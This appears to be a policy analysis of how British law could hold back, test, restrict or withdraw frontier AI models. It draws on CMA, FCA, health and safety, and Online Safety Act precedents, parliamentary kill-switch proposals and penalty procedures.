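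Parliament could try to solve the problem of foreign releases by forbidding the developer to release the model anywhere until the standstill ended. It could take the wording from the takeover Act's rule on conduct abroad. The developer might obey to protect £600 million a year of British revenue. But a worldwide delay would also let Britain control the timing of releases in the markets that supply the other 97 per cent of the developer's revenue, and the US government would probably object to Britain deciding when an American company could sell to Americans. A worldwide delay is realistic mainly if the US government wants one too. The two governments could then run their tests during the same weeks, but they would first have to agree on a timetable. In September the White House had still not published its own testing framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI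 models remains hidden*.

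## Conditions written for a single developer

A standstill lasts a few weeks and covers one release. If the testing authority wants the example developer to behave in a certain way for years, it needs a lasting rule. Parliament could let it write a bespoke condition, which is legally binding only on the company it names.

A general rule binds every company of a certain kind, such as all those that train frontier models. A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal, and regulators often attach conditions to it. A bank that loses its licence, for example, has to stop taking deposits. A developer under a condition written for it alone may not need permission to trade, so if it breaks the condition, it faces an order or a fine but can stay in business.

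### How the CMA writes a rule for one company

Under the DMCC Act, these rules are called conduct requirements. The CMA can impose one only on a company it has designated as having "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity, such as internet search. It can open an investigation if it has reasonable grounds to think it may be able to designate the company, and it normally has nine months to decide.

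The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* lets the CMA designate a company only if the activity in question is linked to the UK, for example by having a significant number of British users. The company must have substantial and entrenched market power, which the CMA judges by looking at least five years ahead. It must also hold a position of strategic significance, for example because of its size or its influence over how other companies behave. Its group must have a turnover of more than £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The example developer has a turnover of £20 billion worldwide and £600 million in the UK, so the CMA couldn't designate it however dangerous its model was.

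The CMA must consult the public before it decides. If it misses the deadline, the law treats it as having decided not to designate. A designation lasts five years, and during that time the CMA can impose conduct requirements that are proportionate to at least one of three aims:

- fair dealing, which means that users get fair treatment and reasonable terms
- open choices, which means that users can choose freely between the company's services and its rivals'
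- trust and transparency, which means that users have the information they need to understand the service and decide whether to use it.

A requirement must also be one of the types permitted by section 20 of the Act (*Part 1 Digital Markets*). The CMA can, for instance, make a company warn users before important changes, or stop it from favouring its own products. The list doesn't include safety. A minister can amend it with Parliament's approval, but that power doesn't cover the three aims, which are in section 19. The CMA might argue that publishing test results helps users make informed decisions, but it could hardly argue that giving officials a model without safeguards does so.

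Next, the CMA consults on the proposed requirement, if it hasn't already done so alongside the designation. It then sends the company a notice containing the requirement, the reasons for it and its start date. The company must appoint an officer to monitor compliance and report to the CMA.

If the CMA has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, it can open an investigation, which normally lasts up to six months. If it finds a breach, it can make an enforcement order to stop the breach, prevent another or address the damage. It can also make an interim order while it investigates, for example to prevent significant damage to someone or to protect the public interest. The CMA usually has to hear the company's side first, but not if that would make the order much less effective. A testing authority with this power could halt the example developer's launch on day 20 if the developer was already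 subject to a condition and appeared to be breaking it.

A company under investigation can argue that its conduct does more good than harm. The CMA must close the case if the conduct benefits users, the benefits outweigh the harm to competition, and users couldn't have had them otherwise. The conduct must also be proportionate and leave effective competition in place.

This defence would work badly for AI testing. A developer that skipped its tests could point to millions of satisfied customers, while the people at risk, such as patients in a hospital attacked by hackers, may never have used the model. No one could weigh the benefits against the danger, because the skipped tests were supposed to measure that danger. A testing law could instead let the developer apply for an exemption before release.

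### Google's fair ranking requirement

On 17 June 2026, the CMA imposed a requirement on how Google ranks search results. It comes into force on 17 December. The CMA's *Fair ranking CR notice* requires Google to use objective criteria and apply the same ones to its own products as to equivalent products from other companies. Google may not consider whether a publisher (anyone who puts content on the web) buys advertising from it or has opted out of its AI features. Google must also give public notice of any "material change" to its ranking.

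Google's duty to give notice is easier to check than the fairness of a ranking, since unfairness would be hard to prove. Google must announce a change at least 30 business days ahead if publishers could act to avoid or reduce its effect. The minimum is 15 business days for other changes that Google can explain and that may cause significant shifts in ranking. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* exclude everyday improvements and specify that a change is introduced when Google begins rolling it out in the UK. Once both sides agree that a change was material, the CMA can prove a breach by comparing the date of the announcement with the date the rollout began.

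Google decides which changes are material, so it could fail to announce an important one. The CMA's *Fair ranking CR compliance reporting notice* (2026) therefore requires Google to describe the changes it considered immaterial and broadly explain why. The CMA can compare that list with publishers' complaints. Google's compliance officer must declare that they have taken reasonable steps to check that each report is complete and accurate.

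The first report is due on 17 January 2027 and the second six months later. Google then reports once a year. If it wrongly treated a change as immaterial on the first day of a reporting year, the CMA might not read about it for 13 months. That delay may be tolerable for search rankings, but an AI developer could have replaced its model several times by then.

Google can depart from the CMA's interpretation if it can show that a different approach meets the requirement. This allows Google to use better methods, but the two may disagree about whether those methods comply. When the CMA consulted on its first proposals for Google, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026) asked for clearer definitions, scope and guidance in two related requirements, on publishers and user choice.

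On 3 June, the CMA imposed a requirement on Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in its generative AI (*Google search publisher conduct requirement*, 2026). Britain already has binding rules for one frontier developer's AI products, though their purpose is fair treatment of publishers and users.

### Firm-specific powers in finance

The FCA already supervises every firm it authorises, so it doesn't need to designate a firm first. Section 55L of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lets it impose a requirement on a single firm that is failing, or likely to fail, the basic conditions for authorisation, or merely because the requirement is desirable to advance one of the FCA's objectives, such as protecting consumers. It can require the firm to do something or to stop doing it, including in activities it doesn't otherwise regulate.

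The FCA can, for example, forbid a firm from disposing of its assets anywhere in the world. If it notifies the firm's bank and the bank pays money out in breach of the requirement, the bank owes the FCA the same amount. A testing law could similarly make cloud companies that host developers' models liable, alongside the developer, if they knowingly help a developer break a condition.

"Desirable" is a very low threshold for imposing a condition. A bank accepts it as part of getting a licence to take deposits, but a developer that needs no licence gets nothing in return. A testing authority should have to identify a specific risk before it imposes a condition.

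The rules for critical third parties are a closer model because they cover technology companies that may need no financial licence. A critical third party is a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. The Treasury designates these suppliers. It gives a company three months to respond to a proposed designation and then takes up to three more to decide, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*.

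The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). All four must follow six broad rules, which the law firm Pinsent Masons compares to the high-level principles for financial firms (*Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*).

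The regulators can also give directions to one of these companies under section 312N of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. A direction can take effect immediately if necessary, and the company can challenge it before a tribunal. A company that obeys in good faith is immune from claims for damages if the direction's purpose is to reduce a threat to the financial system. The example developer might want similar protection from claims by customers who had paid for early access to a model, although an American court might not recognise it.

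| | Conduct requirement | FCA requirement | Direction to a critical third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can receive one | A large company with entrenched market power | A firm the FCA has authorised | A supplier the Treasury has designated |
| Time to bring the company in | Up to nine months, or longer if the CMA extends it | None, as the firm is already authorised | About six months |
| Purpose | Fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency | The FCA's objectives or its basic standards for firms | The financial regulators' objectives |
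| Public consultation on the rule | Yes | No | No |

If enough banks relied on the example developer's model for essential work, the Treasury could designate the company whatever its turnover. But oversight applies only to services for the financial sector, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Regulators could ask what would happen to banks if the model failed, but probably not whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

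### Three draft conditions

Suppose that Parliament lets the testing authority write conditions for a developer because its models may be dangerous. The authority could start with tests before each major release:

> Before you supply a major new model to any customer, give us 14 days of working access to the version you intend to supply, with its safeguards off. Treat every new model as major unless you have run the tests in the annex, every score is below the limit given there, and you have sent us the results.

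The phrase "any customer" stops the developer from passing off an early sale to selected companies as a preview. It also covers customers abroad, which the US government might resist. Because a model counts as major by default, the developer can't avoid testing by sending no scores. The authority can still prove a breach by showing that a customer received the model before officials had had their 14 days.

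A breach is harder to prove if the developer submits low scores from tests it ran with little effort. The annex should therefore specify the tools, the number of attempts and the computing power for each test. The authority could rerun a few tests on models the developer had classed as minor.

The next condition keeps a named safeguard in place. Here it is a filter, a separate program that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones:

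> Keep your biological weapons filter running for every customer in the UK. It must block at least 190 of the 200 dangerous requests we send through ordinary accounts each month. You may replace it if you first show us that the new safeguard passes the same test.

If the condition contained only the first sentence, the developer could obey it with a filter that blocked almost nothing. The test measures whether the filter works, and officials can run it without the developer's help. The last sentence lets the developer adopt a better safeguard.

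The authority should define a breach by the test result, not by the filter's true success rate. If the condition required the filter to block 95 per cent of all dangerous requests, a developer whose filter let through 11 of the 200 test requests could blame bad luck. A filter that really blocked 95 per cent would let through 11 or more about 42 per cent of the time, assuming each request had the same independent chance of getting through. Under the draft wording, 11 failures are a breach whatever the cause. The developer can protect itself by building a better filter, since one that blocked 98 per cent would fail the test less than once in 300 months.

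This condition can't work for the open-weight variant, whose users could simply leave the filter out.

The last condition covers material changes:

> Tell us at least two working days before you change a released model in a way that could make it better at hacking or biology, or weaken its safeguards. Extra training, new tools and giving the model more time to work on a problem always count. You may report urgent safety fixes afterwards. Each month, list every other change and say in a sentence why you did not notify us.

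This draft is the least precise because "could" depends on a prediction, and engineers may disagree in good faith. Naming three kinds of change makes some breaches easy to prove. If customers got a new tool on Monday and the notice arrived on Tuesday, the developer broke the rule. The drawback is that the developer must also report harmless changes. The monthly list is modelled on Google's reporting duty but is due much more often. A change in the model's digital fingerprint that appeared in neither a notice nor the list would be good evidence of a breach.

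### Arguments over tailored rules

Bespoke conditions suit an industry with few companies and different products. A rule that every developer must keep a filter running would make no sense for open-weight models, and a rule that every model must undergo fine-tuning tests would waste time on hosted models that customers can't retrain. Bespoke conditions let officials match requirements to each company's product and relax one company's condition without rewriting everyone else's.

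Conditions written for a single developer can, in principle, keep up with technical change. But the CMA's procedure is too slow for that. Google's fair ranking requirement, for example, will take effect 14 months after the designation it depends on, and the CMA generally has to hold another public consultation to change a requirement. Regulators can issue a direction to a critical third party much faster, but only once the Treasury has designated the company. A testing authority would need to designate developers long before a launch and be able to write conditions within days.

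Tailored rules can also treat rivals unequally. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and only one has to wait for two weeks of tests. If its customers move to the other developer, the condition has cost the tested company money without making anyone safer. The authority could reduce this problem by applying the same core tests to every frontier developer and publishing its reasons for any differences.

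Bargaining power may be a bigger problem. A developer knows its systems far better than the officials who write its conditions, and it can hint that a strict condition would keep its next model out of Britain. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, called for "a bit of sense of humility" in dealing with companies that outspend the British state on innovation. The law firm Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action* (2026) explains that the CMA has accepted negotiated commitments from Apple and Google on their mobile platforms, outside the Act's procedure for commitments. Public consultation makes a weak deal easier to spot, but the authority couldn't publish test questions or safeguard details that would help attackers.

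There is some evidence that American companies will accept firm-specific rules. When the Treasury designated the four cloud providers, Amazon and Microsoft promised to comply, and Google and Oracle expressed support for the aims. But none of them had to delay a product, so their reaction is weak evidence of how a developer would respond to compulsory tests.

The most serious objection to copying the DMCC Act is that the Act selects companies by market power. A small company could build a model that designs pathogens and still fall far below the turnover threshold, and a very large company could qualify with a harmless product. The critical third party rules are better in this respect because they select companies by the damage their failure could do. But officials often can't tell how dangerous a model is until they have tested it. A testing law could therefore apply to developers based on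 something easy to measure, such as training compute, and require evidence of danger only for the stricter conditions.

### A regulator with broad principles

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a flexible regulator that would set broad duties for all frontier developers. Developers would have to avoid imposing intolerable risks on society, protect their models from theft, and give relevant information to regulators, users and companies that build on their models. Each developer would largely decide how to meet these duties.

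The law would initially cover models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The threshold could be 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or a tenth of the computing power used to train the largest model at the time. The regulator would adjust the threshold and could add other criteria, such as dangerous capabilities. Ritchie and colleagues suggest keeping AISI separate from the regulator, as a source of expertise.

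This plan would avoid long investigations into individual companies and treat rivals alike. Broad duties would also keep applying as products change, because a developer can't escape them by inventing a product that the rules don't mention. But breaches would be harder to prove. If the example developer offered three days of access with the safeguards on, it could say that its own tests had shown the risk to be tolerable. The authority would have to show otherwise without having tested the model properly. Under the first draft condition, the authority would only have to show that it hadn't been given its 14 days.

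To reduce the risk that companies leave Britain, the proposal recommends building on developers' existing practices and international commitments. That would make the law easier to accept, but less useful where the existing practice is the problem, as with the offer of three days.

Parliament can combine principles with detailed rules. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes them as two ends of a spectrum, and the critical third party regime already combines six broad rules for all the companies it covers with directions to individual companies. A testing law could likewise place the three broad duties on every frontier developer and let the authority specify what those duties mean for a particular developer. On the first day of the example, the authority could direct the developer to provide 14 days of access. The direction would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge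 it while the tests went ahead.

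## Restricting or withdrawing a model already in use

Suppose the example developer gives the testing authority its 14 days, the tests find nothing alarming, and the hosted model goes on sale. Six weeks later, a security researcher discovers that a few lines of text get past the model's safeguards, so that it will break into hospital networks for anyone who asks. The standstill is over and the developer has broken no condition, so the authority needs a power to act on a model that people already use.

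The regulator could make four kinds of order. A restriction keeps the model available but limits its users, features or uses, for example by turning off the tools that let it run programs. A suspension stops supply for a fixed time, and a withdrawal stops it until the developer fixes or replaces the model. A blocking order requires other companies, such as internet providers, to stop people reaching a service whose owner won't obey.

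The authority should need stronger evidence to restrict or withdraw a model already in use than to hold one before release, and it should take more care over timing. Unlike a hold on a product that customers have never had, such an order can disrupt a hospital the same day.

### What a developer can switch off

The developer of a hosted model controls the copies its customers use, so it can switch the model off, replace it with an earlier version, or refuse requests from one country. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A job is a task running on the company's computers, so the figure is only a rough guide to how fast OpenAI could withdraw a product from millions of customers.

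Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, point out that emergency shutdown systems are common in industry. Refineries and chemical plants have equipment that halts a process in hazardous conditions. Engineers can work out beforehand what pressure is too high for a tank and what will happen when they close a valve, but it is much harder to predict the effects of switching off a model that thousands of businesses use in different ways.

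Going back to an earlier version of a model is often less disruptive than withdrawing it, although the earlier version may have the same weakness. The developer can also block UK users by refusing British internet addresses and payment cards, but some will get around this with a virtual private network, which routes traffic through another country and can make them appear to be in France, for example. A British company with a contract is less likely to try this than a criminal.

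None of these methods works on published weights. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and by 3 December the model ranked first among open-weight models on one independent index, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Moonshot could take down its download page, but it couldn't delete other people's copies. A British order could apply only to businesses that handle or openly use the model: websites that host the files, cloud companies that rent out access, app stores, and firms that run their own copies.

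### Prohibition notices

Health and safety inspectors can stop a dangerous activity without going to court first. Under section 22 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an inspector can serve a prohibition notice on whoever controls an activity that, in the inspector's opinion, carries a risk of serious personal injury. The inspector explains the danger in the notice and forbids the activity until the danger has been dealt with. The inspector doesn't have to show that anyone has broken the law. The notice can take effect immediately or after a stated period, and an appeal suspends it only if the tribunal agrees.

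Safety inspectors sometimes misjudge a risk. In 2013 they served a notice on Chevron because the stairways to a North Sea helideck seemed dangerously corroded. Chevron later had the metal tested, and it was strong enough. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that a tribunal could take the later tests into account, so the notice stayed cancelled. The same rule would suit AI. An order to restrict or withdraw a model could take effect at once and lapse if better tests cleared the model.

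Before release, the authority would have needed two weeks of tests to justify such an order, but now that the researcher has found the flaw, officials could repeat the attack within an hour.

### Recalls and temporary bans

In Great Britain, the General Product Safety Regulations 2005 let safety authorities respond to a suspect product in stages. The authorities can suspend its supply while they organise tests, then forbid further supply if they have reasonable grounds to believe it is dangerous. They can also order its recall from people who have already bought it, but generally only if lesser measures would not be enough.

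The threat of a recall order can be enough to make a company act. Whirlpool announced in 2015 that some of its tumble dryers had a fault that could cause fires. In June 2019, ministers told the company that they intended to serve a recall notice, and it began a recall the next month.

The regulations cover consumer goods, and a court might well refuse to treat a hosted model as a consumer good. A recall also depends on owners wanting to get rid of the product. It would be a reasonable method for an open-weight model that deletes its owner's files, since most owners would stop using it once they knew, but someone who downloaded a model to attack a hospital would ignore the recall notice.

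The FCA can ban a type of product across a whole market. Section 137D of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets it forbid firms to sell a product, or to sell it to certain customers. It normally has to consult first, but section 138M lets it impose a temporary ban of up to 12 months without consultation. It can't simply renew that ban. In January 2020, after the collapse of the investment firm London Capital & Finance, the FCA temporarily banned the mass marketing of speculative mini-bonds to ordinary investors. Wealthy and sophisticated investors could still buy them. The FCA consulted during the year and made the ban permanent in January 2021.

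A testing law could borrow both the power to limit a product to certain customers and the automatic expiry date. For instance, the authority might allow only vetted security teams to use a hacking tool, regardless of which developer made it. Twelve months would be too long for a restriction to last without a fresh decision, because developers replace their models much faster than that.

### Cutting off a service through other companies

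If a developer ignores an order, the authority can put pressure on the businesses the developer depends on. Under sections 144 to 148 of the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can ask a court for business disruption measures against a website or app, but can't impose them itself.

A service restriction order under section 144 requires companies such as payment processors, advertising networks and search engines to stop supporting the service. An access restriction order under section 146 requires internet providers or app stores to impede British users' access to it.

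To get either order, Ofcom must show that the service has failed to comply with an enforceable duty and is still failing. It must also show one of several further grounds, such as that the provider has disobeyed a formal decision or would probably disobey one, or that the risk of harm justifies going to court without such a decision. The court must be satisfied that the order is appropriate to prevent harm to people in the UK and proportionate to the risk. To block access, Ofcom must also show that a service restriction order has not prevented significant harm, or probably would not.

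Sections 145 and 147 provide for interim orders. To make one, the court needs to find only that a failure is likely and that the potential harm is too serious to wait for proof. Section 148 lets Ofcom continue its other enforcement action in the meantime.

If a testing law copied these powers, they would apply only after the developer had broken a duty. A model can be dangerous even if its developer has broken no rule. In that case, the authority would have to order a suspension and then show that the developer had defied it before using them.

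Blocking is also imprecise when applied to AI. An internet provider can block the address of the example developer's service, but it usually can't see which model a customer is using because the request is encrypted. A block aimed at the new model would therefore cut off the older ones too. An order to a payment company would have much the same effect. These measures suit a developer that refuses to obey at all, but they are a poor way to remove a single model.

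### Barring suppliers from critical sectors

On 24 August 2026 the government published amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers stop essential services from using a particular supplier. The proposal adapts the power ministers used to remove Huawei's equipment from Britain's 5G networks (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). It would extend beyond telecoms to data centres, energy, water, transport and health.

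The amendments call the order a vendor-related direction. A minister could give one to an organisation if the minister considered that the organisation's use of a supplier's goods or services created or could create a risk to national security, and that the direction was necessary and proportionate. According to the text UK Parliament published, the direction could ban the organisation from installing a product, restrict its use, or require the organisation to modify, disable or remove it. The supplier could be anywhere in the world.

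Ministers would first have to specify in regulations which organisations could receive directions. Both Houses would normally have to approve the regulations beforehand, but in an urgent case ministers could make them immediately and seek approval within 28 days. Ministers could also set up a scheme requiring organisations to refer planned purchases to them.

Much of this could happen in secret. Ministers would normally have to consult the organisation and the supplier, but could skip this on national security grounds. They could also withhold their reasons and forbid the organisation to reveal that the direction existed. They would have to publish a notice naming the organisation and summarising the direction, but could leave out anything that might damage national security or do unreasonable commercial harm. The notice would not have to name the supplier, and nobody would have to send the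 supplier a copy, so the supplier might not know there was a direction to challenge.

There are good reasons for some secrecy. Announcing that a water company must remove a faulty product could show attackers where to look. But if the product is a dangerous AI model, secrecy also keeps other users from learning about the danger. A hospital might keep using a model that ministers had just removed from a hospital in the next town.

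Parliament would receive an annual report on the number of directions and the kinds of services affected, but couldn't tell from it whether any particular direction was justified. In February, when MPs debated an earlier version of the Bill's power to give directions, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether some parliamentary mechanism could examine directions that ministers had redacted, and the minister answered, "Yes". Spencer raised the matter again two weeks later, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026).

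The government's main concern was suppliers with ties to hostile states, but the wording could also cover an American AI model. Because the direction binds the customer, it could work even if the developer ignored British law. It could also require a hospital to delete its own copy of an open-weight model, although it might be unclear who had supplied the model.

The power would be of little use against the flaw the researcher found, because it covers only risks that come from the organisation's own use of the product. A hospital that uses the model to write letters doesn't make it easier for criminals to use the same model for an attack.

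### The emergency shutdown proposals

Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron, with Baroness Harding's support, proposed a last-resort power in the Lords that would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems used by a substantial number of people or by any essential services. Clement-Jones called it a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

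Ministers would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a compromise of an important network that posed a catastrophic risk. The amendment's definition of such a risk included a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The Bill's definition of a compromise includes anything that enables a break-in, so ministers might have been able to act before an attack took place.

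The amendment included more safeguards than the phrase "kill switch" suggests. Within seven days of a direction, ministers would have had to report to Parliament and take steps to arrange a debate. If officials closed premises or turned systems off themselves, the company could have gone to the High Court, which could have cancelled the action or ordered compensation. But the amendment set no maximum length for a shutdown, and before restarting, the company would have had to report on the incident and take measures to prevent another.

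Alex Sobel proposed a Commons version that would have covered data centres and the AI systems they used or deployed, according to ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*.

The government at first seemed open to a narrower power. On 4 September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. They did not publish a draft or say whose access they might restrict. A week later they rejected the shutdown power. The Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). The government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed by Slashdot in *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch'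 Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

That argument is right about misuse from abroad. It is weaker when an AI system runs inside a British hospital or power station, because disconnecting it there removes that danger. The peers' proposal covered both situations, so the government's reply addresses only part of it.

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers who want kill switches have not made clear who would use them, what they would shut off, and when that would be justified. The peers answered all three questions, but closing a data centre would also stop the unrelated businesses that rent space there. For a single dangerous model, an order to its developer would be more precise.

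Clement-Jones also proposed a more limited power for AISI. AISI could have set safety standards for certain frontier systems and required a company to suspend or restrict a system that failed them, if its capabilities posed a material risk to the networks behind essential services. This is closer to what a testing regime needs, and it could be used without a catastrophe. The drawback is that AISI would become an enforcer.

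### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Sobel's private member's bill would give ministers the broadest powers. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage UK security by overpowering or evading the government, armed forces, police or intelligence services. The bill would ban developing such systems and regulate "precursor skills", including hacking and the ability to develop weapons.

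Under clause 26, the home secretary could serve a suspension notice on someone who had broken the law or was likely to, if continuing the activity created a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. The notice would have to state its duration, but the bill sets no maximum.

Clause 29 would be more useful to a testing authority because it doesn't depend on a breach. The home secretary could give an emergency direction if a precursor skill had reached, or was approaching, a level that posed a material risk to UK security. The direction could require the developer to stop or restrict a system for up to six months. To renew it, the home secretary would have to review the evidence and give Parliament a statement of reasons. The home secretary would also have to consider whether a milder measure would be enough.

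If a court convicted a developer of one of the main offences, clause 17 would require it to order that the relevant weights and every copy be forfeited, and then destroyed unless investigators needed them. The court could make that order, but couldn't enforce it against files in Virginia or on thousands of other people's computers. Clause 38 limits the offences to activities that take place at least in substantial part in the UK, though someone who directs those activities can also commit an offence. The example developer trains and probably runs its models in America, so it might not commit an offence by ignoring a direction.

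Figueiredo says the bill is unlikely to become law. Its six-month limit on emergency directions would still be worth copying, with a shorter period for widely used models.

### Evidence, decisions and time limits

A testing law could require more evidence, and a more independent decision, as the orders became more severe.

| Order | Evidence | Who decides | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | A repeatable test or a real incident that points to serious harm | The testing authority | 28 days, renewable once |
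| Suspension | The same, with reasons why a restriction would not be enough | The authority, with a judge's approval within three working days | 28 days, renewable by a judge |
| Withdrawal | Proof that a serious risk probably exists and that the developer can't or won't fix it | The authority, after hearing the developer | Until the developer fixes the problem, with a review every six months |
| Blocking | Defiance of an order, and a risk of significant harm in the UK | A court | Until the developer obeys |

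Customers of a hosted model don't get the version without safeguards. Before restricting or withdrawing such a model because of a bad test result with the safeguards off, the authority should therefore also show that someone could get around the safeguards without unusual skill, or that someone already has. For an open-weight model, it can assume that users will remove them.

The authority should also consider what an order would change. If Kimi K3.1 Pro can carry out the same attack, withdrawing a hosted model in Britain would do little to hinder criminals and may deprive people defending networks of a useful tool. Smith points out that in October someone used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language which experts estimate is used by 70 per cent of websites. But any developer could use a rival's model as an excuse, so the authority should accept this argument only after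 giving both models the same test.

There is a reasonable case for letting ministers decide. They see secret intelligence, answer to Parliament, and can weigh a suspension against its effect on relations with the United States. The testing authority knows more about the model but may be unaware of a planned attack.

The supplier power leaves too much to the minister's judgement. It applies when the minister "considers" that there could be a risk, and the minister also decides how much of the reasoning to disclose. Judges tend to defer to ministers on national security, so a company would struggle to show that the minister was wrong. Ministers also face pressure from other governments and from companies that might invest in Britain, which could lead them to suspend a harmless model or leave a dangerous one in use.

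A compromise would let a minister order a suspension based on secret evidence, under the same 28-day limit, but require the minister to show that evidence to a judge in private. The public notice should name the model so that users know which one to stop using, unless naming it would help an attacker.

### A hospital that depends on the model

Suppose a hospital uses the example developer's hosted model to sort scans by urgency and draft letters to patients. Suspending the model immediately would stop hackers from using it, but it could also delay an urgent scan.

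In the case the researcher discovered, the hospital's use isn't dangerous, so the authority could let the hospital keep a version that reads scans and writes letters but can't run programs, on accounts that only its staff can open. Attackers who stole a password would then get nothing useful.

It would be harder if the hospital's own AI agent were causing the damage, for example by deleting backups, because an exemption would then protect that agent. The authority should make the hospital remove the agent's ability to change or delete records at once, and give staff a few days to take over the rest of its work. There are precedents for phasing an order. Inspectors can delay when a prohibition notice takes effect, and a vendor-related direction would have to allow a reasonable time for each step. In October 2022, ministers gave 35 telecoms operators until the end of 2027 to remove Huawei from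 their 5G networks.

Officials at the testing authority won't know which patients a sudden shutdown would harm, so the order should let the hospital apply for more time on the same day, with a senior doctor explaining why. Ideally, the hospital would already have practised working without the model. The peers wanted AI providers and data centres to rehearse a shutdown, but their amendment would not have required customers to do so.

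### The two variants of the example developer

For the hosted model, the authority would first repeat the researcher's attack through an ordinary account. If the attack worked, the authority could order the developer the same day to stop the model running programs for unvetted British customers. The order should let the developer instead go back to its previous model while it repairs the safeguards, if that model resists the attack. Many developers would make the change worldwide, because a separate British version would be extra work and the flaw would embarrass them in every market.

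If the model were still dangerous without its tools, the authority could suspend it but exempt the hospital. The developer earns about £46 million in Britain in 28 days, and would lose only part of that while its other models stayed on sale. If the developer disobeyed, the authority could ask a court to act against its payment companies and app stores. A British order wouldn't stop a criminal abroad from using the model unless the developer changed it worldwide.

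For the open-weight variant, the authority would be acting six weeks too late. It could order the developer to take down the files, websites with British operations to stop hosting them, and cloud companies to stop renting out the model. Hosts could find exact copies by their digital fingerprint, but even a slight change to the weights would produce a new fingerprint, and automated searches might miss the altered copy.

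Ordering British businesses to delete the model would make sense if the model were damaging its users' own systems. If criminals were using it to attack hospitals, the order would probably do more harm than good, because hospitals would delete their copies and the criminals would keep theirs. The authority would do better to tell hospitals how the attack works and help them repair their networks, perhaps using the same model to find the weak points.

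## Civil penalties

If a developer ignores an order to hold back or restrict its model, the first consequence in British regulation is usually a civil penalty, a fine that a regulator imposes without going to a criminal court. The regulator needs to find only that the company more likely than not broke the rule. For a criminal fine, a prosecutor has to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, and the company is also convicted. A regulator may have to choose between the two. Under the Online Safety Act, for example, nobody can bring criminal proceedings once Ofcom has imposed a financial penalty, according to SCL's *Ofcom provisionally finds suicide forum in breach of Online Safety Act*.

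Money from a civil penalty goes to the Treasury, while compensation goes to the people a company has harmed and depends on what they lost. If hackers used the example developer's model to attack a hospital, the hospital would have to sue to recover its losses. A daily penalty is a civil penalty that grows each day until the company complies.

### From provisional notice to penalty

Ofcom's case against Kick Online Entertainment, which operates the pornography site motherless.com, went through every stage. According to *Investigation into Kick Online Entertainment S.A’s compliance* (2025), Ofcom opened the case on 30 July 2025 to check whether the site was keeping children out, and sent the company an information notice the same day. Kick didn't reply, so Ofcom began investigating that failure too.

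The next stage was a provisional notice of contravention. Section 130 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom issue one if it has reasonable grounds for believing that a company has broken a duty. Kick received its notice on 19 November, with the facts, Ofcom's reasoning and its proposed action. The company then had 20 working days to reply with arguments and evidence. Under section 132, Ofcom can't issue its final decision, called a confirmation decision, until that period has ended. To issue it, Ofcom must be satisfied that the company broke the duty.

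Ofcom issued the confirmation decision on 11 February 2026. It fined Kick £800,000 for having no effective age checks between July and late December, and £30,000 for ignoring the information notice. It also ordered the company to list all its pornographic sites and set a daily penalty of £200, for up to 60 days, until it did.

Kick introduced age checks within six weeks of the provisional notice, before it owed anything, and Ofcom credits its own enforcement action for the change. The information notice was less successful. Ofcom still had no answer 28 weeks after sending it, and the daily penalties could not total more than £12,000. The £30,000 looks like a standard fine for small sites. The provider of fapello.com received the same fine and daily rate, and Ofcom (2026) fined another pornography company £30,000 in September for not responding.

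The example developer's launch is 21 days away, and Kick had longer than that just to make representations. Ofcom can go faster, and gave the provider of a suicide forum ten working days. A testing authority might allow two working days when the only question is whether the developer met a deadline, and more when the facts are in dispute.

Under Schedule 13 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a penalty must be appropriate and proportionate, and Ofcom must consider the effects of the failure and anything the company has done to put it right. Ofcom's guidelines make deterrence the "central objective", according to Slaughter and May's *How does Ofcom set penalties under the OSA*. Under the guidelines, officials should also consider how long the breach lasted, what the company gained, whether it acted deliberately or recklessly, and how well it co-operated.

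The final penalty can't be higher than the one in the provisional notice. If Ofcom proposed £1 million and later learned that the breach was much worse, it would presumably have to start again with a new notice. Officials therefore have a reason to propose a high figure and reduce it if the company responds well.

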